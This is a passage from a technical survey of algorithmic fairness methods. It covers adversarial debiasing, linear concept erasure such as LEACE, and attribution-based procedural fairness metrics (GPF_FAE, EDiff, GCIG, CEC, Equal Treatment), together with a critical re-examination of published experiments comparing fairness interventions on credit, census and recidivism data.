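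They proved that a representation that still contains the attribute can fool the adversary as well as one without it and perform better on the task, so adversarial training may select it. The proof assumes simple linear layers on top of a fixed representation. In experiments without that restriction, they compared each classifier's accuracy on the less common combinations of label and attribute with that of a classifier that did not use the attribute. Adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap on a dataset of sentence pairs but did not eliminate it. On two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the attributes, it made no significant difference.

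### Erasing a concept with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) describes a way to erase an attribute without training a probe. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a person's group if, and only if, the average representation is the same in every group. The method edits each representation x as follows:

new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − average x)

W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, the method deletes one direction, and no other linear edit with the same guarantee changes the representations less on average.

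The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose a hidden number is always 0 in one group and is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the other. Both groups average 0, so the method leaves the number unchanged, but squaring it identifies the group because the result is always 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

Linear classifiers can also keep a disparity after erasure, because equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates. In one experiment, *LEACE* erased gender from BERT representations of short biographies and used a logistic regression to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations.

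He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested the method on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs to measure how much a nonlinear classifier can still recover. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the data used to fit the method, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. A developer who checked only the linear classifier would have concluded that the attribute was gone.

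Their second test shows that erasure can make a model worse at its task. The task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After erasure, every linear score must have roughly the same average for patients with and without a tube, so a linear detector of collapsed lungs must give lower scores to many patients who have both a tube and a collapsed lung. The detector's ranking score fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube, with a score of 0.771.

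He and colleagues proved that the conflict is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are associated. In that case, no edit can hide the attribute from linear readers both overall and among people with the same outcome without also destroying the linear signal for the task. Their alternative erases the attribute only within each outcome. On the X-rays, it restored the detector's score to 0.865 with about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis.

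Researchers have tried to extend erasure to nonlinear readers. *LEACE* conjectures that this is infeasible in general without damaging the representation, because a network could in principle encrypt the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) propose a gradual method designed to guard against nonlinear readers and track how much usefulness the representation loses. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods, especially on representations from more capable models, which keep concepts more separate.

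### Unstable training

Adversarial training is also difficult to get right. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy" and warn that it diverges quickly with poor settings. They trained their own census model for equalized odds, but at first it tended to end up closer to demographic parity. They solved this by raising α throughout training while shrinking the step size.

Elazar and Goldberg found that stronger adversaries made training harder. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the network learned nothing about sentiment in its first five passes through the data. It never learned the task with ten adversaries, or with one adversary when they raised λ to 5. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still lists unstable optimisation and incomplete erasure as weaknesses of nonlinear adversaries.

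Settings that work on one dataset may fail on another. Shkabrii and colleagues trained models to predict whether celebrities would be labelled attractive, then reduced one sex to 5% of the training data without retuning. The gap in positive predictions between the sexes was 54.0 percentage points for an ordinary network and 52.3 for adversarial debiasing, so the adversary had almost no effect. Their own method, which confines information about sex to a part of the representation that the classifier doesn't receive, reduced the gap to 18.2 points under the same conditions.

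### Information present and information used

If an attacker succeeds, the group can be read from the hidden representation. Elazar and Goldberg infer from this that the classifier's decisions probably depend on the group. Kumar and colleagues reply that a feature can be present without being used. For example, if the last layer gives zero weight to the only number that reveals the group, an attacker can still read the group perfectly, but the score does not depend on that number.

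There is good evidence that how easily an attribute can be read from a model's representation does not always reflect how much the model uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares image classifiers trained on biased data with classifiers trained on balanced data. The attribute was about equally readable in both, but the balanced classifiers were much more accurate for the worst-off group. Deleting the attribute's direction from the biased classifiers did not affect their performance. In the attractiveness task, with the original training data, Shkabrii and colleagues' method cut the gap in positive predictions from 52.8 points to 18.3. A linear classifier could still read sex with 88.2% accuracy from the part of the representation used for prediction, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

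Testing whether a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. The most direct one is to change the attribute in the input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Kumar and colleagues could do this with sentence length, but it is much harder with an author's race or gender, because nobody knows exactly how the rest of the text should change.

The alternative is to erase the attribute inside the network and see how the output changes. *LEACE* reports such a test on BERT, which erased part-of-speech information and used the deletion of random directions as a control. Erasure did the most damage in layer 11, so the model relied on the information most there, even though earlier research had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

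Erasure can wrongly suggest that a classifier uses the attribute if it also removes task features, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and on the X-rays. Kumar and colleagues propose applying the same procedure to a classifier that cannot have learned to use the attribute, for instance because all its training examples came from one group. If that classifier's output also changes, the erasure is damaging something else. A convincing test would therefore erase group information among people with the same outcome, compare the effect with that of random deletions, and leave that classifier's scores unchanged.

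The test also has to be applied at the right layer. In the network that swaps income and tenure, no group information remains after the swap, so erasing it there has no effect. Erasing it at the input would change individual scores. But this would show only that the group affects the scores, which is also true of the artificial model with a weight of −0.6 on the group. That model adds a constant to one group's scores and weighs its other feature identically for everyone, while the swapping network changes which feature counts for more. To distinguish them, an analyst has to compare how the features contribute to the scores of similar people from different groups.

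## Measuring whether a model reasons alike about two groups

Several metrics now measure how differently a model uses its features for two groups. All of them start from attributions such as SHAP values or integrated gradients. They differ in whose attributions they compare and what they hold fixed, and these choices determine which models count as fair.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard treat the metrics as partial checks of a single condition, which they call conditional invariance:

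P( E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a ) = P( E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b )

Here E(X) is a person's list of attributions, S is any set of such lists, X_rel is the set of features relevant to the task, and a and b are two groups. Among people with the same relevant features, the attributions must have the same distribution in every group.

Whether a model meets the condition depends heavily on which features count as relevant. A lender that uses one formula for income and tenure meets it if both features are relevant, because those two numbers determine the attributions. If only income is relevant, the same lender fails whenever people in one group have longer tenures than people with equal incomes in the other. The definition excludes proxies from X_rel, but income often carries some information about the group, so someone has to decide how much of that information a relevant feature may carry.

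The condition is also hard to check because nobody belongs to both groups, so an analyst can't observe the same person's attributions in each. Every metric needs a substitute for the missing observation, such as a similar person, an edited record or a different baseline.

### Similar people and edited records

The metric in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, GPF_FAE, uses similar people. The analyst picks 50 people at random from each group and pairs each of them with the person in the other group whose features are closest. The SHAP values of the resulting 100 pairs form two sets, E₁ and E₂, one per group. The distance between the sets is the maximum mean discrepancy:

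MMD² = (average k within E₁) + (average k within E₂) − 2 × (average k between E₁ and E₂)

The function k compares two lists of attributions, giving a value close to 1 if they are similar and closer to 0 the more they differ. The analyst then shuffles the 200 lists between the two sets many times. GPF_FAE is the p-value of this test, roughly the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the distance between the original sets. Higher values are better, and a model counts as procedurally unfair at 0.05 or below.

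A p-value reflects the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. With only a few pairs, GPF_FAE missed some models that the researchers had built to be unfair, but it detected them as the number of pairs grew. A value of 0.40 can therefore mean that the attributions are similar or that the sample is too small.

Poor matches cause the opposite error, making a fair model look unfair. The researchers also built models they regarded as fair, using only features with little correlation to the protected attribute. GPF_FAE was at least 0.94 on eight of nine datasets but only 0.525 on German credit data, where the test set had 200 people and the pairs weren't very similar. It rose to 0.708 when they looked for matches among all 1,000 records. They recommend searching at least 1,000 people and suggest generating artificial matches for smaller datasets.

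In another check, they raised a logistic regression's weight on the group label step by step, and GPF_FAE fell as expected. Raising that weight only changes a constant added to one group's scores, so the check doesn't test whether the metric detects a model that weights income differently for each group.

Germino, Zhao and colleagues, in *Explanation Difference* (2025), avoid matching by editing each person's record. Their metric, EDiff, changes the group label, leaves everything else as it was, and adds up the changes in the attributions:

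EDiff = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ | φⱼ(xᵢ, A = 0) − φⱼ(xᵢ, A = 1) |

where φⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j and n is the number of people. The ideal value is zero.

Take the lender that swaps its weights on income and tenure between groups, and suppose the groups are equally large. For an applicant with income 0.4 and tenure 0.5, where the average of each is 0.3, the SHAP values are:

| | In group 0 | In group 1 | Difference |
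|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Tenure | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| Group label | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

This applicant adds 0.04 to the sum. SHAP assigns half of the swap's effect to the group label, because the effect depends on both the label and the features. A lender that used one formula for both groups and added a flat bonus of 0.04 for group 1 would also get 0.04, but SHAP would assign all of it to the group label. Since a bonus and a change in how the features count give the same total, an analyst has to look at the breakdown to tell them apart.

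The edited record may also be unrealistic. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard object that changing a person's race but not their postcode can produce a combination that rarely occurs in a segregated city.

### One person, two baselines

GCIG, from *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, leaves the person unchanged and varies the baseline. For a person with true outcome y, the baseline b(y, g) is the average member of group g with that outcome. With two groups, the metric is proportional to

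‖ u(x; b(y, 0)) − u(x; b(y, 1)) ‖

where u(x; b) is the list of integrated gradients, scaled to length 1. The paper's text scales by the Euclidean length and its algorithm by the sum of absolute values, so different implementations can give different numbers.

The idea is that a person's explanation shouldn't depend on which group provides the point of comparison. But for a linear model with weights w, the difference before scaling is

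IG(x; b(y, 0)) − IG(x; b(y, 1)) = w ⊙ ( b(y, 1) − b(y, 0) )

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The person's own features have dropped out. What remains is a penalty for using any feature whose average differs between the groups, even if the model uses it identically for everyone.

Suppose a lender weights income by 0.5 and tenure by 0.3 for everybody. Among people who repay, average income is 0.5 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, and average tenure is 0.4 in both. For a repayer with income 0.4 and tenure 0.5, income contributes −0.05 measured from group 0's average and +0.05 measured from group 1's. Tenure contributes 0.03 either way. After scaling to Euclidean length 1, the two lists of contributions are 1.71 apart, out of a possible 2, so the metric shows a nearly maximal disparity even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone.

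In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, which appeared two months after GCIG, Popoola and Sheppard derive the same term and call it spurious because it "depends on group distribution differences rather than model discrimination". One could still defend GCIG as a way to limit a model's use of features that reveal the group. For linear models, though, it would then measure which features the model uses, not whether it uses them the same way for both groups.

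A related result holds for any model, because integrated gradients add up to the difference between two scores. The unscaled attributions can agree only if f(b(y, 0)) = f(b(y, 1)), so the average repayers from the two groups must receive the same score. This condition on scores is close to the outcome criteria that GCIG was meant to supplement.

### Two people, one baseline

Popoola and Sheppard's later metric, counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC), pairs each person with the nearest member of the other group who has the same true outcome. It measures nearness only on "financial features", which must reflect the ability to repay, be legal to use and not be strong proxies. Both people's attributions start from the same baseline b, the average for the first person's group and outcome:

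CEC(x, x̃) = ½ ‖ u(x; b) − u(x̃; b) ‖ = sin(θ/2)

Here x̃ is the matched person and θ is the angle between the two lists of attributions. The score is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A model's CEC is the average score over all pairs.

Matching on the true outcome is meant to ensure that the two people are equally creditworthy. But Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approved, so the recorded outcomes can be misleading.

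They combine the comparison of attributions with a comparison of decisions to define four regimes:

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | A: fully fair | B: hidden bias |
| Different decision | C: outcome unfair | D: severely unfair |

Their main concern is Regime B, which they also call hidden procedural bias. Assigning people to regimes requires a cut-off on the CEC score. Even a model that applies one formula to everyone can end up in Regime B.

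Suppose a model adds two features with equal weights, the baseline is zero, and a matched pair has values (2, 1) and (1, 2). The attributions equal the values, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, and the CEC score is 0.316. Both people score 3 and get the same decision. With a cut-off of 0.3, the pair would still count as a case of hidden bias, although the two people differ only in which feature is stronger.

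A perfectly matched pair treated by two different formulas can have a lower CEC score, and so look better, than an imperfectly matched pair treated by one. For example, under the swapped weights, two applicants who both have income 0.4 and tenure 0.5 have attributions of (0.20, 0.15) and (0.12, 0.25), measured from zero with each group's own formula. Their CEC score is 0.24.

Popoola and Sheppard accept that a model that treats the groups identically can have a positive score, but they argue that the quality of the matches limits how large the score can be. Scaling each person's attributions to length 1 undermines this argument for people close to the baseline. Suppose the baseline has income 0.40 and tenure 0.40, and the lender uses the weights 0.5 and 0.3 for everyone. Two matched applicants both have tenure 0.40, but their incomes are 0.41 and 0.39. Income contributes 0.005 for the first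 and −0.005 for the second, and tenure contributes nothing for either. After scaling, their attributions are exact opposites, so this very close match gets the worst possible score.

Scaling can also hide a real difference. If the lender halved every weight for group 1, people with identical features in the two groups would still have attributions in the same direction, so the CEC score would be 0 despite the difference in weights.

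An auditor could also compute the score for matched pairs within a single group as a baseline. Differences in those pairs can't come from group membership, so only a higher score for cross-group pairs would suggest that the model reasons differently about the two groups.

### Whole groups

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compare entire groups without matching anybody. Their criterion, Equal Treatment, requires a model's attributions to be statistically independent of the group:

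( φ₁(X), …, φ_d(X) ) ⊥ A

To test for Equal Treatment, an analyst trains a classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to guess people's group from their attributions. The analyst calculates the chance that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Under Equal Treatment, this chance is 0.5. If it is higher, the analyst can apply an attribution method to the inspector to find which features revealed the group. As with the probes used in adversarial debiasing, a failure to guess the group may only mean that the classifier was too weak.

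Equal Treatment implies that the scores have the same distribution in both groups. If the list of attributions is independent of the group, anything calculated from that list alone is also independent of the group, including the score, which is the average score plus the sum of the person's SHAP values. Any cut-off shared by both groups then gives equal approval rates, so a gap in approval rates at a shared cut-off proves that Equal Treatment fails.

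However, a model can give two groups the same distribution of scores and still violate Equal Treatment. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the score is the sum of two features. In one group, the first feature follows a bell curve centred on 2, and the second is equally likely to take any value between −3 and −1. In the other group, the two distributions are swapped. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, but measured from the overall average of zero, the first feature contributes 2 on average in one group and −2 in the other.

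*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), by a co-author of the earlier paper, describes a similar case, in which a model favours a group on one feature and disfavours it on another so that the biases cancel. Ferrara argues that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. The counterexample doesn't support this, because its model adds the same two features with the same weights for everyone. The attributions differ because the groups have different feature values.

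Equal Treatment is therefore stricter than applying the same criteria to comparable people. It is conditional invariance with no features counted as relevant. If the two groups' repayment rates differ, a score calibrated within each group can't satisfy Equal Treatment, because its average in each group equals that group's repayment rate and Equal Treatment requires the two averages to be the same.

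### Stability and quality of explanations

Other metrics compare properties of the explanations and not their content. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, measure how much people's attributions change when their features change slightly, and take the difference in average stability between two groups:

GESD = | S₀ − S₁ |, where S is the group average of 1 / (1 + change in attributions)

*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) extends this to combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, and gives more weight to comparisons involving the least stable explanations. Zhao and colleagues (2023), as summarised in Popoola and Sheppard's survey, compare explanation quality, for example by measuring how much a model's accuracy drops when the features the explanation ranks highest are hidden.

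*MESD* justifies measuring stability by arguing that different people should get different explanations, but equally reliable ones. But two groups can have equally stable explanations based on different criteria. For the lender with swapped weights, both formulas respond equally strongly to small random changes in income and tenure, so GESD is zero.

### Five test cases

The table shows how the five main metrics respond to five simple lenders. Only the second and fourth lenders use the group label as an input.

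| Lender | GPF_FAE | EDiff | GCIG | CEC | Equal Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One formula, but one group earns more | Passes if matches are close | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 unless matches are exact | Fails |
| Weights on income and tenure swapped between groups | Fails, given enough pairs | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Fails |
| One formula that includes postcode, a proxy | Passes if matches share a postcode | 0 | Above 0 | Usually above 0 | Fails |
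| Income counts for one group and against the other | Usually passes | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Can hold |
| Same score for everyone | Passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Holds |

EDiff is the only metric that is zero for the first lender and positive for both lenders with group-dependent formulas. It can distinguish them only because those two lenders use the group label directly. If a model doesn't use the label, editing the label changes neither the score nor the SHAP values that describe the model's formula, so EDiff is zero no matter how many proxies the model uses. For example, a network that switched between sets of weights according to postcode would still get a perfect EDiff of zero.

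GPF_FAE has a milder version of the same problem. If two people match on every feature, including postcode, a model that doesn't use group as an input must give them the same attributions. The metric therefore detects proxies only when the matched people differ on them. They do differ on strong proxies, because few people in the other group have a similar value. CEC excludes postcode from the matching, so matched people often live in different postcodes and the score can reflect the model's use of postcode.

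A metric that compares sets of attributions can miss that a model treats two groups in opposite ways, as the fourth lender shows. Suppose income has the same distribution in both groups and is symmetric around its average. The lender raises the score for above-average income in group 0 and lowers it by the same amount in group 1. An applicant in group 0 whose income is 0.1 above average then gets the same attributions as one in group 1 whose income is 0.1 below. The two groups' attributions have identical distributions, so Equal Treatment holds, even though applicants from different groups with the same income get opposite attributions. GPF_FAE uses pairs to select people but then compares the two sets as a whole, so this lender would usually pass.

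The last lender passes on every metric because its attributions are all zero, so a good result on any of them means little without a measure of accuracy. CEC is also unpredictable for models that are almost constant, because the scaling gives tiny attributions as much weight as large ones.

### How far to trust the attributions

All these metrics inherit the weaknesses of the attribution method they use. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* reports that, on logistic regressions, GPF_FAE gave almost the same results with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each feature by its slope. This agreement is unsurprising because, for the log-odds of a logistic regression, each method gives a feature its weight times its value, up to a constant that is the same for everyone. It is therefore little evidence that the methods would agree on neural networks.

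EDiff adds another source of error. Germino and colleagues compute it with FastSHAP, a separate neural network that learns to estimate SHAP values quickly. They acknowledge that such an explainer can't fully reproduce the model and may have its own biases, and that another method could give different results.

Correlated features are a deeper difficulty because the two versions of SHAP handle them differently. Both have to fill in values for the features they haven't yet revealed. The interventional version draws those values from the whole population, while the observational version draws them from people who have the same values for the features already revealed.

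Suppose a lender's records contain both monthly and annual income, and its model uses the monthly figure for group 0 and the annual figure for group 1. Everyone gets the same score as they would from a single formula. Interventional SHAP gives most of the credit to monthly income in group 0 and to annual income in group 1, so a metric based on it would show a difference in reasoning. Observational SHAP splits the credit equally between the two figures in both groups, provided income doesn't differ between the groups, so the difference disappears. The interventional version describes the formula and the observational version describes the information the formula relies on, so an auditor has to decide which of these matters.

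For the same reason, an attribution of zero for the protected attribute doesn't show that a model's scores are independent of it. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. People with −2 or 2 are in one group, and people with −1 or 1 are in the other. If the model's score equals this feature, both versions of SHAP assign group membership an attribution of zero. Yet with a cut-off of 1.5, the model approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

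Explanations may also be less accurate for smaller groups. LIME, an attribution method that *GESD* averages with SHAP, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around each person. Popoola and Sheppard argue that this works less well where the data are sparse or the decision boundary is complicated, as they more often are for minorities. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, they also cite Dai and colleagues (2022) for the finding that minority groups may receive less informative explanations. A difference in attributions between a large group and a small one can therefore come from the explainer even if the model treats both alike. To rule this out, an analyst would have to check how well the explanations reproduce the model's scores within each group.

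A developer can also manipulate attributions to mislead an auditor, so a good result is weaker evidence if the developer controls what the auditor can examine.

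## Experiments that test the interventions on reasoning as well as outcomes

Popoola and Sheppard make the strongest claim about the standard interventions. They conclude from their experiments that data repair, threshold adjustment, constrained training and adversarial training "all failed to reduce procedural bias", because these methods work on predictions and ignore the model's explanations. A good test of this claim needs an intervention that narrows the outcome gap. It also needs to compare the same model with and without the intervention, and to compute attributions for the same function in both cases. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

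### Five interventions on credit and income data

Popoola and Sheppard trained neural networks on four datasets: German Credit (1,000 borrowers), the Adult census data, 2024 American mortgage applications, and 10,000 invented applicants. One network was unconstrained. The others used the disparate impact remover, threshold adjustment, the reductions method, Lagrangian training or adversarial debiasing, all aimed at equalized odds. They trained each network five times, holding out a different fifth of the data for testing each time, and averaged the results.

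The experiments measured reasoning with the CEC score, which is 0 when matched people have attributions in the same direction. "Hidden bias" in the table is the share of people in Regime B, who receive the same decision as their match but have a CEC score above the chosen cut-off.

| Method | German Credit: odds gap | CEC | Hidden bias | Adult: odds gap | CEC | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
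| Unconstrained | 0.210 | 0.559 | 68% | 0.124 | 0.478 | 68% |
| Data repair | 0.339 | 0.536 | 91% | 0.297 | 0.582 | 91% |
| Threshold adjustment | 0.182 | 0.547 | 92% | 0.351 | 0.602 | 92% |
| Reductions | 0.212 | 0.544 | 90% | 0.048 | 0.600 | 93% |
| Lagrangian | 0.252 | 0.561 | 68% | 0.140 | 0.479 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.135 | 0.556 | 71% | 0.158 | 0.485 | 67% |

On German Credit, no intervention changed the CEC score by more than 0.023. A score of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees between two people's attributions, so the explanations for matched borrowers were very different under every method.

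The three interventions mainly increased how often matched people got the same decision, so the jump in hidden bias from 68% to about 90% looks worse than it is. In the unconstrained network, another 24% of people were in the category "different decision, different reasoning", so about 92% were already above the cut-off. Popoola and Sheppard describe this shift and count it against the methods, since standard fairness metrics can no longer detect the problem. But fewer comparable people now get different decisions, which many would call progress.

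The matching may also explain much of the high scores. On German Credit, the researchers matched people on only seven of the 20 features. The network also uses the others, which can differ between two matched people for reasons unrelated to sex. On the invented data, where they matched people on all ten features that determine the outcome, the unconstrained network scored only 0.293.

### An impossible result for threshold adjustment

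On Adult, the CEC score was 0.602 with threshold adjustment and 0.478 without it. Changing the cut-offs does not change the score's attributions, so it can't have caused this difference. Popoola and Sheppard define CEC on the network's score, but they do not specify in their implementation details which function they explained when a method outputs decisions. Integrated gradients does not work on a yes-or-no decision, so 0.602 was probably computed on a different network or a smooth stand-in for the decision.

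The mortgage results suggest that the problem is not limited to threshold adjustment. Popoola and Sheppard report each method's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The unconstrained, Lagrangian and adversarial networks all scored about 0.99, high enough to suspect that some input reveals the lender's decision. Data repair, threshold adjustment and the reductions method scored between 0.756 and 0.765. Yet the unconstrained network's equalized-odds gap was only 0.006, so there was almost nothing to correct and no reason to lose so much accuracy. The three lower-scoring methods may have run on a different base model or on differently prepared data, although the paper reports the same architecture for all.

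The result on the invented data is even harder to explain. The ten financial features are independent of the group, and the outcome depends only on them. The disparate impact remover doesn't alter a feature that has the same distribution in both groups, so it should have preserved all the useful information, but F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.552.

The reductions method did well on the same data, with an F1 of 0.964 and a gap of 0.023, but its CEC score was 0.624, more than twice the unconstrained network's. A network this accurate must come close to the formula that generated the outcomes. That formula is a weighted sum of the features on which the researchers matched people, so matched people should have had similar attributions. The high score more plausibly comes from how the researchers computed attributions for a method that chooses at random among several classifiers.

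### Interventions that did not improve outcomes

Only cases in which outcomes became fairer can support the claim that making outcomes fairer leaves a model's reasoning unchanged, and several of these interventions made outcomes less fair. On the Adult dataset, threshold adjustment raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.124 to 0.351, and data repair raised it to 0.297. On the invented data, threshold adjustment raised the gap from 0.049 to 0.596. A rise that large on 10,000 records points to an error in the set-up.

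Lagrangian training appears to use the same set-up as the unconstrained network, and its CEC score was always within 0.002 of that network's. But it never reduced the outcome gap by more than 0.001, so its results are weak evidence of what a successful correction does.

Adversarial debiasing offers the clearest evidence for the view that outcomes can become fairer without reasoning becoming more similar. It reduced the outcome gap from 0.210 to 0.135 on German Credit and from 0.049 to 0.026 on the invented data, while accuracy held up. The CEC score barely changed, going from 0.559 to 0.556 and from 0.293 to 0.292. However, the German Credit results varied so much between the five runs that the improvement in outcomes there is uncertain.

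Popoola and Sheppard also added a penalty for unequal odds to the training loss on German Credit. The share of people with hidden bias rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, and Popoola and Sheppard infer that a fairness constraint can make hidden bias slightly worse. These percentages match 148 and 150 people out of 210, so the rise may amount to two people. The penalty also failed to reduce the equalized-odds gap, which rose from 0.26 to 0.35.

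Of the interventions in the table, only the reductions method on Adult clearly narrowed an outcome gap while CEC rose. The gap fell from 0.124 to 0.048, and CEC rose from 0.478 to 0.600. The method's results on the mortgage and invented data cast doubt on how its attributions were obtained. Otherwise, this would be the study's best evidence that fixing outcomes can push reasoning further apart.

### How well the outcome gap predicts the explanation gap

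Two months earlier, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* had compared the same methods using GCIG, the metric that holds a person fixed and varies the baseline by group. Lower values are better.

| Method | German Credit | COMPAS | Adult | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| Data repair | 0.202 | 0.147 | 0.255 | 0.169 |
| Threshold adjustment | 0.210 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.116 |
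| Reductions | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.245 | 0.120 |
| Lagrangian | 0.188 | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Adversarial | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.190 | 0.174 |

GCIG was lower than in the unconstrained network in ten of the 20 comparisons, higher in eight and the same in two, though many of the differences are too small to matter. These figures do not show a general failure. On German Credit, adversarial debiasing lowered GCIG from 0.190 to 0.152 and the outcome gap from 0.333 to 0.217, with almost no loss in F1.

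On Bank Marketing, a dataset about which bank customers open a deposit account, both threshold adjustment and the reductions method lowered GCIG by about 30% and narrowed the equalized-odds gap from 0.076 to about 0.05. However, F1 fell from 0.538 to 0.253 with threshold adjustment and to 0.449 with the reductions method. The improvement in reasoning is therefore doubtful for the reductions method and can't be real for threshold adjustment.

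The threshold row should be identical to the unconstrained row but is not, perhaps because the two rows describe different networks. The researchers trained a base model for threshold adjustment from the same family of architectures as the unconstrained network, and they tuned every method separately. GCIG differs between the two rows by up to 0.057, in both directions, which gives a rough idea of how much it can vary for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Most of the other differences in the table are no larger.

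The researchers then tested whether the equalized-odds gap predicts GCIG across 140 runs (seven methods on four datasets, with five runs each). The correlation was 0.244, so the equalized-odds gap accounted for about 6% of the variation in GCIG. Within single datasets, the correlation ranged from −0.117 on COMPAS to 0.383 on German Credit, and it was statistically significant only on German Credit.

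The remaining 94% includes differences between datasets, random variation between runs and any errors in the attributions, so it cannot all be attributed to a separate dimension of fairness. One of the seven methods, the researchers' own, trains directly on GCIG and so lowers it whatever happens to the outcome gap. A correlation across different methods also does not show what happens to one model's reasoning when a developer narrows its outcome gap.

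A more basic problem with the COMPAS results is that one of the inputs in the GCIG study probably reveals whether the person reoffended. The study's unconstrained network reached an F1 of 0.967, which is possible only if more than 93% of its predictions are correct. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, an ordinary network predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data with 68.1% accuracy.

Such a leak would also explain why the unconstrained network and four of the six other methods have the same F1 and the same equalized-odds gap (0.023) to three decimal places, since an intervention can change little when an input reveals the answer. The study presents these identical gaps, alongside GCIG values that differ by a factor of more than five, as a leading example of models with equally fair outcomes and very different reasoning. The example needs to be repeated on data without the leak.

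A further test on COMPAS has the same flaw. Adding a penalty for unequal odds raised GCIG from 0.030 to 0.034, which the study reports as a 14% deterioration. The outcome gap did not change. The network without any fairness penalty scored 0.030 in this test but 0.193 in the main comparison, a discrepancy far larger than the supposed effect.

### Rankings on nine datasets

Germino and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used nine datasets, some with two protected attributes, for a total of 12 combinations of dataset and attribute. They split the data ten times, tuned nine methods, including three versions of their own, and ranked them on each measure, with 1 as the best. The table gives the average ranks of the standard interventions and of a network trained only to maximise F1.

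| Method | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | EDiff | GPF_FAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 6.59 | 6.09 | 6.05 | 4.72 | 2.06 |
| Threshold adjustment | 3.67 | 3.41 | 5.10 | 5.38 | 7.75 |
| Data repair | 6.50 | 6.63 | 5.12 | 4.74 | 2.29 |
| Reductions | 3.91 | 3.61 | 6.96 | 4.57 | 5.09 |
| Adversarial | 6.43 | 6.69 | 7.45 | 6.77 | 6.08 |

EDiff measures how much the attributions change when only the group label changes, and GPF_FAE tests whether similar people from the two groups have similar attributions. Germino and colleagues report that the reductions method and adversarial debiasing are effective for group fairness but do worse on procedural fairness than a network with no fairness method. The EDiff results support this for the reductions method, which improved both outcome measures by more than two ranks but lost almost a full rank on EDiff.

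Adversarial debiasing's bad EDiff rank is not evidence of a conflict between outcomes and reasoning, because the method did poorly on everything. It ranked about as badly as the ordinary network on demographic parity and slightly worse on equalized odds.

Threshold adjustment and data repair both ranked about one place better than the ordinary network on EDiff. The effect of data repair may be small but real, since F1 hardly changed. Outcomes hardly changed either, so the repair did not achieve its purpose.

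Threshold adjustment's better rank on EDiff must come from something other than the reasoning behind the score. EDiff depends on the scale of the output, so a model whose output varies less gets smaller attributions and a smaller EDiff. Threshold adjustment had one of the worst ranks for F1, so weaker predictions could account for its lower EDiff. On GPF_FAE, threshold adjustment ranked worse than the ordinary network. The two metrics also give conflicting results for the reductions method, which did slightly better than the ordinary network on GPF_FAE, though the difference is within the margin of error.

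Average ranks don't show how large these differences were, and Germino and colleagues give only one example of their size, from data on whether law students pass the bar exam at the first attempt. In one trial, a network trained with adversarial debiasing predicted success at almost exactly the same rate for men and women, with a difference of 0.0003. Its EDiff was 0.43, the worst of any method in that trial. Most of the disparity was in the contribution of sex itself, which counted against men and offset their advantage on other features.

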